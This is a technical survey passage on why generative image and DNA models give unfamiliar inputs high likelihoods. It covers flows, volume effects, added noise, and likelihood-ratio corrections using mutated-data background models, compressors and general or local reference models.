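### Flows that learn local pixel correlations

The entropy identity doesn't explain why a model trained only on images of animals and vehicles fits house numbers so well that encoding them takes only 0.332 extra bits per dimension. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal workings of the flows.

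Each layer of RealNVP or Glow leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the rest:

new value = (old value + t) × eˢ

The sum of the s values is added to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies what remains after the shift, and a latent vector with large values has a low density. A large s therefore raises the overall likelihood only where −t accurately predicts the old value. As a result, an image gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

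In RealNVP, hidden and visible pixels often alternate in a chessboard pattern, and a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. A flow trained on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothing. The s values were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which are common in simple images.

A flow can accurately predict hidden pixels in unfamiliar images even when a whole half of the image is hidden. In a three-layer flow trained on images of clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly from the top, but the later layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The flow could not have learned to do this from the appearance of clothing. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

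Kirichenko and colleagues then inserted a narrow bottleneck into the networks that compute s and t, so that the networks could no longer copy fine detail. In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the likelihood of digits below that of clothing and left the likelihood of clothing about the same. In a model trained on CelebA, it narrowed the gap, but house numbers still received a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

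Training the flow on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73, and for CelebA against SVHN from 0.06 to almost 1. The features had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain why flows fail on pixels. However, the classifier had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so its features contain information that a flow trained on pixels doesn't have.

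Flows can also be trained to give two datasets different likelihoods. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA did both, but the likelihood of SVHN remained similar to that of CIFAR-10.

This evidence fits well with the entropy account, since an image with predictable pixels takes few bits to encode. It also explains why KL(q‖p) is so small for house numbers, because much of what the flow learned from photographs applies to them too. The details of the mechanism are specific to flows, but PixelCNNs and VAEs also show the reversal. A similar explanation is plausible for PixelCNNs, because they predict each pixel from nearby ones.

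### High density with little mass

A model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to volume. Probability is density times volume, so a region with high density can still have a very low probability if its volume is tiny.

They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution component is a thin plate, and the OOD component is a needle. Suppose the plate has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the needle has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle, its peak density is about ten times that of the plate, because its probability is concentrated in a volume 10,000 times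 smaller.

If the needle is the in-distribution component and the plate receives one sample in a thousand, the plate's peak density is only a ten-millionth of the needle's. To give the plate a high density, the model would have to move most of its probability there, and it would then generate OOD samples. This explains why the reversal is one-way. Only data that vary in fewer directions than the training data can have both a high density and a negligible probability.

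The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which data vary around it. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it from the trained model and accept an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. For CelebA, the AUROC was only about 0.65 with either model. These figures somewhat overstate practical performance because they are computed with the best pair of thresholds at every false positive rate, which a designer cannot identify without OOD examples.

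The same experiments support the conclusion from the Gaussian table. With a flow trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.987. A likelihood ratio using a background model in the style of Ren and colleagues lowered the AUROC to 0.302, and a correction based on compressed file size lowered it to 0.771.

Kamkari and colleagues partly agree with the entropy account, but they criticize both it and the typicality account for assuming that the in-distribution and OOD data overlap. They think it very likely that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The identity still holds if they are right, because it only requires the model to give OOD inputs some probability. But their objection counts against the idea that a perfect model would show the same reversal. If the two sources share no images, a perfect model gives every OOD image a probability of zero,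 and KL(q‖p) is infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this point, so misestimation by the model must explain at least part of the reversal.

### Adding noise to house numbers

If the house numbers in SVHN receive a high likelihood because of their low entropy, raising their entropy should remove the advantage. Kim and Yoon tested this on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels.

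The size of this effect is about what the entropy account predicts. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension on the scale used for images. Adding independent noise to images gives a total entropy at least as high as the noise's, so any model's average negative log-likelihood on the noisy house numbers must be at least 3.40 bits per dimension. The 2018 Glow model averages about 3.46 bits per dimension on photographs. Noise too faint to hide the digits is therefore enough to remove almost all of the house numbers' likelihood advantage, even before counting any KL divergence.

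But besides changing entropy, noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, as the local-correlation account requires, and raises the data's intrinsic dimension by spreading them in every direction. All three explanations therefore predict that the AUROC will rise. The experiment also doesn't control the KL term, which a second test suggests matters. Kim and Yoon replaced the OOD images with pure Gaussian noise and varied its strength. A flow trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at about the same low strength as one trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than one trained on CIFAR-10. They consider the entropies of CelebA and CIFAR-10 comparable, so entropy alone cannot explain the difference between those two flows.

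A detector cannot add noise only to OOD inputs, because identifying those inputs is its task. Kim and Yoon therefore add more noise to images that a pretrained classifier scores as less similar to the training data, and then measure the likelihood under the flow. With ResFlow, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. Discarding the image and giving the flow only the noise raised it slightly further, to 0.994. The classifier's similarity score alone reached 0.995, so the likelihood did not improve detection on this pair.

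## How does a background model correct the likelihood?

Reynolds and colleagues could train their universal background model on recordings of other speakers. A designer who has no OOD examples needs a substitute, and Ren and colleagues made one from the training data. They corrupted the data enough to destroy its specific content, trained a second model on the result, and subtracted the second model's log-likelihood from that of the model trained on the original data.

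### Background and semantics

Ren and colleagues assume that every position in an input, such as a pixel or a DNA base, is either background or semantic. The background follows general statistics that many sources share, and the semantic part contains patterns specific to the training data. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the lawn is background and the dog is semantic. In text, common words such as "the" are background. In a genome, the semantic part consists of motifs, short recurring patterns of bases.

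If the two parts arise independently, the likelihood is a product:

p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_S)

Here x_B is the background part and x_S the semantic part. An OOD image with a large, plain background can get a high likelihood from the first factor alone. A detector could avoid this by using only p(x_S), but nobody tells it which pixels are semantic. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model r removes the need to know:

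log p(x) − log r(x) = [log p(x_B) − log r(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log r(x_S)]

If both models fit the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket is large for in-distribution data if the main model concentrates its probability on the semantic patterns of the training data while the background model spreads its probability more widely.

The argument therefore has three premises: the parts are independent, both models fit the background equally well, and the main model is sharper on semantics. The first is false for most real data, since a lawn makes a dog more likely and a ship less likely. But autoregressive models, which Ren and colleagues used in all their experiments, can do without it. Their log-likelihood is a sum with one term per position, and any sum can be split into two groups:

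log p(x) = sum of log p(x_d | x_<d) over background positions + the same sum over semantic positions

where x_<d stands for everything before position d. This split is exact even if the parts depend on each other. The background terms cancel as long as both models predict the background positions equally well from whatever came before, including any semantic positions.

### Training on mutated data

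To corrupt a training input, the algorithm visits each position and, with probability μ, replaces its value with a random one. Ren and colleagues took the idea from genetic mutation. For images the new value is one of the 256 pixel values, and for DNA it is one of the four bases. With μ = 0.1, the procedure selects about 78 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. (In the paper's pseudocode, the random value can equal the old one, which for DNA happens a quarter of the time. The main text excludes this.)

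The designer then trains a second model, with the same architecture as the first, on the mutated data. The designer can also add L2 regularization, which penalizes the network's squared weights with strength λ. Like the noise, this penalty makes the background model less likely to memorize detail. Ren and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Bishop showing that adding noise and L2 regularization are equivalent under some conditions. Scoring an input requires running both models and subtracting, so the method takes twice as long as plain likelihood.

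With μ = 0 and no regularization, both models learn from the same data, so the score reflects little more than random differences between two training runs. With μ = 1 in the pseudocode's version, the background model is trained only on random values and learns a uniform distribution, so the score ranks inputs the same way plain likelihood does. Ren and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments.

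### An example with 784 pixels

In an invented example, a picture of clothing is in-distribution and a handwritten digit is OOD. Both models give each background pixel a log-probability of −0.25 nats. The main model has learned the structure of clothing, so it predicts clothing pixels better than the background model does, but the two models predict the digit's strokes equally well.

| | Clothing | Digit |
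|---|---|---|
| Background pixels, either model | 384 × −0.25 = −96 | 640 × −0.25 = −160 |
| Object pixels, main model | 400 × −3.75 = −1,500 | 144 × −5.00 = −720 |
| Object pixels, background model | 400 × −4.25 = −1,700 | 144 × −5.00 = −720 |
| log p(x) | −1,596 | −880 |
| log r(x) | −1,796 | −880 |
| Likelihood ratio score | +200 | 0 |

The digit's log-likelihood is 716 nats higher than the clothing's because fewer of its pixels are hard to predict. The log-likelihood ratio is 200 nats higher for the clothing, so the clothing looks more familiar under that score. The two log-likelihoods are close to the averages Ren and colleagues measured with PixelCNN++, about −1,590 nats for clothing and −890 for digits.

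In practice the background terms cannot cancel exactly, because the corruption affects the background too. Suppose μ is 0.3. A background model that fits the mutated images well must allow for random values even in a plain black region, so it gives a black pixel there a probability of only about 0.70, while the main model can give it nearly 1. This difference adds about 0.36 nats to the score for every background pixel, which raises the scores of images with large backgrounds. The digit in the example has 256 more background pixels than the clothing, so the gap between their scores would shrink from 200 nats to about 110.

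### Results on images

Ren and colleagues tested the method on the two standard image pairs and on a new benchmark of bacterial DNA. These are the AUROCs, averaged over ten training runs:

| In-distribution and OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio, mutation only | Ratio, mutation and L2 | Classifier, clean or mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.508 |
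| Known and newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.635 |

With Fashion-MNIST as the in-distribution data and MNIST as the out-of-distribution data, the ratio almost completely removed the reversal. At a true positive rate of 80%, the detector wrongly accepted 0.1% of the digits, down from 100%.

Several observations support the background explanation for this pair. An image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels, and the images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals and the digit 1, which leave much of the picture empty. When Ren and colleagues mapped each pixel's contribution, they found that the log-likelihood came mainly from the background, while the ratio came mainly from the object. The ratio scores of digits clustered around zero, while those of clothing were mostly positive. Striped dresses and sandals with high straps had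 the lowest ratios among the clothing, so a detector would mainly raise false alarms for garments with unusual patterns.

The improvement for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was nearly as large but varied more across the ten runs. The standard error was 0.032 with mutation only and 0.042 with L2 regularization, compared with 0.001 for the best version on clothing. An ensemble of 20 image classifiers, helped by class labels, did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.946.

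### The bacterial DNA benchmark

Ren and colleagues chose a third test closer to a practical problem. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes from a public US database in September 2018 and sorted them by genus, the taxonomic level above species. Ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, are in-distribution. Sixty genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 are the OOD data for tuning, and another sixty discovered since 2016 are the OOD data for the final test. The in-distribution test data come from the original ten genera but include only genomes released since 2016, so the training and test sets share no genomes.

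This split by date simulates training a system on the bacteria known at one time and then using it on bacteria discovered later. Ren and colleagues cut the genomes into pieces of 250 bases, a typical length for the fragments that sequencing machines read, and sampled 100,000 pieces per genus. The task is close to near-OOD detection because the old and new genera are mixed across the bacterial family tree.

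The main model, an LSTM, predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its likelihood was only a weak detector, partly because of GC-content, the percentage of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A model that had learned only that 65% of bases are G or C would give each G or C a probability of 0.325 and each A or T a probability of 0.175, so replacing an A with a G would add 0.62 nats to the log-likelihood. A 250-base sequence with a GC-content of 70% would then score 31 nats higher than one with 50%, regardless of which genes they contain.

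The ratio was roughly independent of GC-content on this benchmark and raised the AUROC to 0.755, the highest of the methods tested. An adapted version of ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, came second at 0.697. At a true positive rate of 80%, the ratio still accepted 47% of sequences from unknown genera, down from 66% for plain likelihood. Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) acknowledged in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models* that this was not accurate enough for real applications.

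Classifiers also struggle with this benchmark. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared several methods for making a classifier's confidence more reliable and tested them on a mixture of known and unknown genera. Even among sequences classified with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Later papers on classifiers also test on genomic sequences, including *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which trains a single network to become less confident as inputs move away from its training data.

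The ratio generally detects an unknown genus better when it is less closely related to the known ones. For each of the sixty test genera, Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance to the nearest training genus by comparing how often short sequences of bases occur in their genomes. This distance had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratio's AUROC, which was 0.904 on *Moorea*, at a distance of 0.293, but only 0.535 on *Lelliottia*, at 0.095. A close relative presumably shares many of the patterns that the main model has learned, so little distinguishes it even after the background is removed. The ensemble of 20 classifiers did worse than the ratio over the whole benchmark, but it reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*, and its AUROC had a correlation of only 0.277 with distance. This suggests that the two approaches detect different kinds of novelty.

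### A classifier trained on the same kind of noise

A classifier trained to distinguish samples from two distributions can approximate their likelihood ratio without estimating either density, as *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. If the training set contains equal numbers of clean and mutated inputs, a perfect classifier's log-odds that x is clean equal log p(x) − log r(x), the score that Ren and colleagues compute with two generative models.

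They also tested such a classifier, and it failed, as the last column of the results table shows. On images it did no better than guessing. They suggest that features good for spotting mutations may not generalize to OOD inputs. Mutated images are full of isolated specks, and a network can identify them by the specks alone. A clean picture of a digit has no specks, so such a network would classify it as unmutated, just as it would a picture of a shirt.

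The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because on images Ren and colleagues chose the classifier's mutation rate from values between 0.00001 and 0.1, whereas the background model used rates from 0.1 to 0.3. Still, the difference between 0.455 and 0.994 is hard to attribute to the ideal ratio of clean to mutated data, since both methods are meant to approximate such a ratio. It more likely comes from how trained generative networks behave on inputs unlike anything in their training data. The factorization argument describes how these networks would need to behave for the method to work, but it doesn't show that training will produce this behaviour.

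### Choosing μ and λ

The background model never trains on OOD data, but Ren and colleagues used some to choose μ and λ. For Fashion-MNIST, they picked the values that best detected the letters of NotMNIST, and for CIFAR-10 they used greyscale copies of its own photographs. They describe the settings as easy to tune, but their own results raise doubts about this. These are the AUROCs against NotMNIST from one of the ten runs:

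| | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| λ = 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| λ = 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |

Five of the nine combinations rank letters as more familiar than clothing, and a sixth performs close to chance. The best combination, which detects digits almost perfectly, scores only 0.798 on letters.

Ren and colleagues also propose tuning without any OOD data, by slightly mutating in-distribution data and treating the result as OOD. With a mutation rate of 2%, this procedure selected μ = 0.1 and λ = 100 and gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, not far below 0.994. But in the table, the same combination has an AUROC of 0.414 on NotMNIST. A designer who followed this procedure would get no warning that the detector, which works on digits, fails on letters.

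The procedure worked better for DNA. The stand-ins had a mutation rate of 10%, because bacteria of the same family have sequences that are about 90% identical on average. Tuning on these stand-ins led to the same settings as tuning on the real OOD genera from 2011 to 2015. The exact settings also mattered less. With a λ of 0.0001, the validation AUROC stayed between 0.764 and 0.775 for every μ from 0.01 to 0.2.

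Seemingly minor choices can also matter. Rescaling the input pixels from [0, 255] to [−1, 1] and training for longer lowered the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST to 0.936.

In *MLR-OOD*, Bai, Ren and Sun object to any tuning on OOD data. In practice, an unfamiliar sequence might come from another bacterium, a virus or human contamination, and settings chosen for one of these may not suit the others. To test this, they extended the DNA benchmark with bacterial genomes released up to October 2021 and with new datasets of viruses and plasmids, which are small DNA molecules separate from the chromosome. Of the three mutation rates they tried, 0.1 worked best for viruses and 0.2 for plasmids.

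GC-content also influenced the ratio score again on the new data. The score fell as GC-content rose in the viral sequences, and rose slightly with it in the plasmids. One possible reason is that mutation changes GC-content, which the background model is supposed to preserve. Random bases have a GC-content of 50% on average, so a mutation rate of μ = 0.2 changes a source's GC-content from 70% to 66%. The background model then learns a slightly different composition from the main model, so the effect of GC-content does not cancel in the ratio.

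Bai and colleagues propose a method with no such settings. They train a separate LSTM on each known class, take the highest log-likelihood, and subtract the log-likelihood under a Markov chain, a simple model that predicts each base from the few before it. They fit the chain to the test sequence itself, so it needs no corrupted data. On bacterial sequences of at least 1,000 bases, the AUROC exceeded 0.9, well above that of the ratio of Ren and colleagues. Most of the gain came from modelling the classes separately, which requires class labels and much more computation, rather than from changing the background model. The highest class likelihood beat the earlier ratio even without the subtraction, which made the results on viruses slightly worse.

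### When does subtraction help?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, derive a condition that does not depend on splitting inputs into background and semantics. They define the gap of a score as its average over in-distribution data minus its average over OOD data. A detector needs this gap to be positive, and a wider gap usually makes detection easier. Because the ratio is a difference of two log-likelihoods, its gap is the gap of log p(x) minus the gap of log r(x). Subtracting the background term therefore changes the gap by

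(mean of log r(x) over OOD data) − (mean of log r(x) over in-distribution data)

This is positive only if the background model gives the OOD data a higher average log-likelihood than the in-distribution data. In the 784-pixel example, the background model gives the digit 916 nats more than the clothing, which changes the gap from −716 to +200 nats.

To undo a reversal, the background model must favour the OOD data by more than the main model does. The wide reference in the previous section's Gaussian example failed because it favoured the narrow OOD data by less than the main model did.

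The standard image pairs meet the condition because digits and house numbers are easy to predict, even for a model trained on noisy pictures of other things. If the datasets are swapped, a background model trained on corrupted house numbers will probably still give them a higher likelihood than photographs, so subtracting its log-likelihood removes part of a correct signal. Li and colleagues confirmed a small loss of this kind with VAEs, on which the method also does poorly without the swap. With SVHN as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC fell from 0.999 for plain likelihood to 0.979 for the ratio. Kamkari and colleagues found a much larger loss with a flow on the same pair.

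The condition concerns averages, so it doesn't determine the AUROC, which also depends on how widely the scores vary. A designer without OOD data also can't check whether the condition holds. Using a background model that favours simple inputs amounts to assuming that unfamiliar data will be easier to predict than familiar data.

### When the background is informative

General statistics can also distinguish OOD data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) treats viral sequences as OOD for models trained on human ones. The viral sequences contain more A and T, so composition alone helps identify a sequence's source. Three measures of a model's uncertainty separated the two groups with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.89. A background model that cancelled composition would discard part of the evidence that distinguishes them.

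Plain likelihood can be enough when unfamiliar sequences differ this much from familiar ones. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a language model trained on DNA from wastewater and intended for pandemic monitoring. Its developers used no background model and flagged a sequence as unfamiliar if its average negative log-likelihood was above 3. They tested this on 5,000 sequences each from the wastewater data, the human genome, the mouse genome and a random generator. The threshold clearly separated the wastewater sequences from the rest, and the human and mouse sequences scored more like the random ones than like the wastewater ones. This test was easier than the one with newly discovered bacteria, partly because the familiar sequences came from the model's own pretraining data.

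Other systems don't use likelihoods. *Taxonova*, which identifies bacteria from a gene they all share, has no OOD detector of its own. A separate program first rejects any input that doesn't resemble that gene. This filters out protein-coding genes and random sequences, but an undiscovered species of bacteria also carries the gene, so its sequence would probably pass.

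## What else can serve as the reference distribution?

Nobody knows the true distribution of OOD data, so every practical method uses a substitute, which Zhang and Wischik call an OOD proxy. In their framework, Bishop's proxy is a constant, and the proxy of Ren and colleagues is a model of mutated training data. Other methods use a file compressor, a model of images in general, or a model that uses only a few pixels at a time.

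The framework also covers detectors that nobody designed as ratios. A common one flags an input when a classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so that its prediction has a high entropy H(x). Zhang and Wischik point out that this is a likelihood ratio test against

r(x) ∝ p(x) × e^H(x)

because dividing p(x) by r(x) leaves e^−H(x). They know of no work on what samples from this r would look like. The same trick turns almost any score s(x) into a ratio, by making r(x) proportional to p(x) × e^−s(x). It is therefore no evidence in a detector's favour that someone can write it as a ratio. What matters is whether r resembles the OOD data that the detector will meet, and Zhang and Wischik leave open how to achieve that.

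They also suggest defining the semantic features of the training data as those that the reference lacks, which avoids dividing images into objects and backgrounds. Changing the reference therefore changes which features count as semantic.

### The length of a compressed file

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary lossless image compressor as the reference. A compressor can serve as the reference distribution because it implies a probability model.

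Suppose the compressor turns each image x into a file of L(x) bits, and no file is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where a file ends. Now produce a long stream of bits by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the stream begins with the file for x is 2^(−L(x)). A stream can begin with only one of the files, so these chances add up to at most one, and

r(x) = 2^(−L(x))

works as a probability distribution over images. If the chances add up to less than one, rescaling them adds the same constant to every log r(x) and leaves the ranking unchanged. The score, in bits, is

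log₂ p(x) − log₂ r(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

This is the number of bits that the trained model would save compared with the compressor. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

In a hypothetical example, a picture of a house number takes 2.1 bits per dimension under a model of photographs and 2.9 in the compressor's file. Its score is the difference, 0.8 bits per dimension, or about 2,460 bits over 3,072 dimensions. A typical photograph takes 3.1 under the model and 4.2 in the file, so its score is 1.1. The house number has the higher likelihood by 1 bit per dimension, but the photograph has the higher score.

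Serrà and colleagues chose this reference because they believe that an image's complexity largely determines its likelihood. To test this on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, they divided images of random noise into square blocks and gave each block its average colour. They repeatedly doubled the block width from one pixel to 32, where the whole image is one colour. The log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They attribute the rise to falling complexity, but averaging also pulls the colours towards mid-grey. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, and averaging over 32 × 32 pixels reduces this to 2.3. The variance account of Nalisnick and colleagues therefore also predicts the rise.

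They also compared log-likelihoods with compressed sizes across twelve datasets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation ranged from −0.90 to −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, it ranged from −0.75 to −0.78. The datasets included pure noise and single-colour images, which probably strengthened the correlation. The two quantities can disagree on ordinary pictures. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.414 on CelebA, while Glow's likelihood had 0.621. On SVHN, the two AUROCs were close, at 0.077 for compressed size and 0.083 for the likelihood.

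These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, a modern image compressor, as the reference. CIFAR-100 is a companion set of photographs in 100 classes and serves as near-OOD data:

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
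| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 (not OOD) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5 throughout, but it isn't for Glow because Serrà and colleagues computed the in-distribution scores on training images, which a model can fit more closely than new images from the same source. This probably accounts for some of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++ shows almost none of this effect, and its ratio is barely better than guessing on CIFAR-100.

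In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on held-out images, using the older PNG format as the compressor. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.754 on SVHN and 0.573 on CIFAR-100. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.787 and 0.683 with PNG and training images. The compressor also made detection worse where plain likelihood already worked, lowering the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744 with SVHN as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Kamkari and colleagues later found a similar result.

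The choice of compressor can determine how well the score of Serrà and colleagues detects OOD data, although they describe the score as parameter-free. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST with MNIST as OOD, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 0.974. Without OOD data, a designer cannot directly test which compressor suits the task.

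### A model of images in general

A compressor predicts pixels by fixed rules, which can differ from the rules a neural network learns. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead use a second generative model as the reference. It has the same architecture as the first but is trained on a million pictures drawn at random from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small photographs.

They reason that a convolutional network learns much the same local patterns from any set of natural images because it processes each image through small sliding windows. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the general collection ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96 for every pair of models.

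In a further test, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated local texture from content. They broke images down into waves of different frequencies and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with their positions in another. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation below 0.05 with that image's likelihood and above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths.

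The architecture contributes to this. A version of Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, fitted Fashion-MNIST much worse than the usual version, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. But its plain likelihood detected MNIST images with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the usual version.

These are the AUROCs for Glow with different references:

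| In-distribution and OOD data | None | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 and LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

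The general Glow beats PNG on every dataset pair, but still does poorly when one CIFAR dataset is in-distribution and the other is OOD. The general PixelCNN++ is a better model of images than the general Glow, but a much worse reference for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that its advantage over Glow is much larger on CIFAR photographs than on SVHN house numbers. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore penalizes the photographs more. When both models were PixelCNN++, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.944.

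The condition of Li and colleagues can mislead because it concerns only averages, as the last row of the table shows. The general Glow averages 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.34 on SVHN. When SVHN is the in-distribution data, subtraction therefore narrows the average gap between the two datasets by 1.07 bits per dimension, but the AUROC still rises to 1.000. This is probably because largely the same images are easy for both models to predict, so subtraction also removes much of the variation within each dataset.

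Schirrmeister and colleagues also looked for the part of Glow's likelihood that is most useful for detection. Their Glow works at three scales. It sets aside half of its values after the first scale and half of the rest after the second, and the last scale handles what remains on a 4 × 4 grid. This last scale captures more of an image's overall shape and less of its texture. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its contribution to the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.929 without any reference. Taking the ratio at that scale alone lowered the AUROC to 0.836. The ratio over the whole image had the highest AUROC of the three, 0.939, perhaps because most of what the reference is meant to cancel arises at the earlier scales.

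A more specialized reference can do better than a general one. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was in-distribution and three other types were OOD. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533, the ratio to the general photo model had 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four scan types had 0.783. But this last model was trained on the same OOD scan types that the detector had to find, and designers usually can't arrange that.

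One general model can serve as the reference for many detectors, which saves training. For text, the reference can be a pretrained language model. The ratio doesn't completely isolate content, though. Schirrmeister and colleagues ranked 120,000 pictures from the general collection by their score under the CIFAR-10 detector. The top pictures included birds and planes, which are CIFAR-10 classes, but they were also mostly simple and tended to be blue.

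### A model that sees only nearby pixels

If the patterns that different image sources share are local, a designer can build a reference from the training images alone by using a model that can learn only local patterns. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, do this with an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood. With their usual horizon of three pixels, the neighbourhood is the three pixels to the left and a strip directly above, three rows high and seven pixels wide, for 24 pixels in all. Samples from the model have plausible textures but show no recognizable objects.

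The score is the log-likelihood of a full PixelCNN minus that of the local model. Zhang and colleagues interpret it by treating the full model as a product of two parts, p(x) ∝ p_local(x) × p_nonlocal(x), so an image needs both plausible textures and a plausible arrangement to be likely under the full model. Subtracting the local log-likelihood leaves the log of the non-local part, up to a constant.

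They trained both models on CIFAR-10 and also measured how well FLIF compresses the same images. The first three columns below give their average costs in bits per dimension, and subtracting the full model's cost from each reference's gives the average ratio scores in the last two:

| Test images | Full model | Local model | FLIF | Score with FLIF | Score with local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
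| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 4.19 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.93 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 0.02 |

Using the rest of the image, rather than local patterns alone, saves about 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but only about 60 on a CelebA face and none on an SVHN house number. What the full model learned beyond local patterns therefore helps little on other kinds of image. Because of this difference, the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA, compared with 0.113 and 0.602 for the full model's likelihood. With Fashion-MNIST as in-distribution data and MNIST as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.074 to 1.000.

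With FLIF as the reference, faces score slightly higher on average than the in-distribution photographs. This seems at odds with the AUROC of 0.776 that Serrà and colleagues reported for PixelCNN++ and FLIF on CelebA, though they used a different model and resized the faces differently. Zhang and colleagues understate the results that Serrà and colleagues obtained with FLIF on CelebA. The figures they quote, 0.736 and 0.535, are the results for CIFAR-100.

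The FLIF column also undermines a threshold that Serrà and colleagues suggest, which flags an image whenever the compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the model does. They expect this to happen with unfamiliar images because a compressor is general-purpose. But the PixelCNN trained on photographs encodes house numbers in far fewer bits than FLIF does, so this rule would accept typical house numbers. The ratio detects them only because the model saves even more bits relative to FLIF on photographs.

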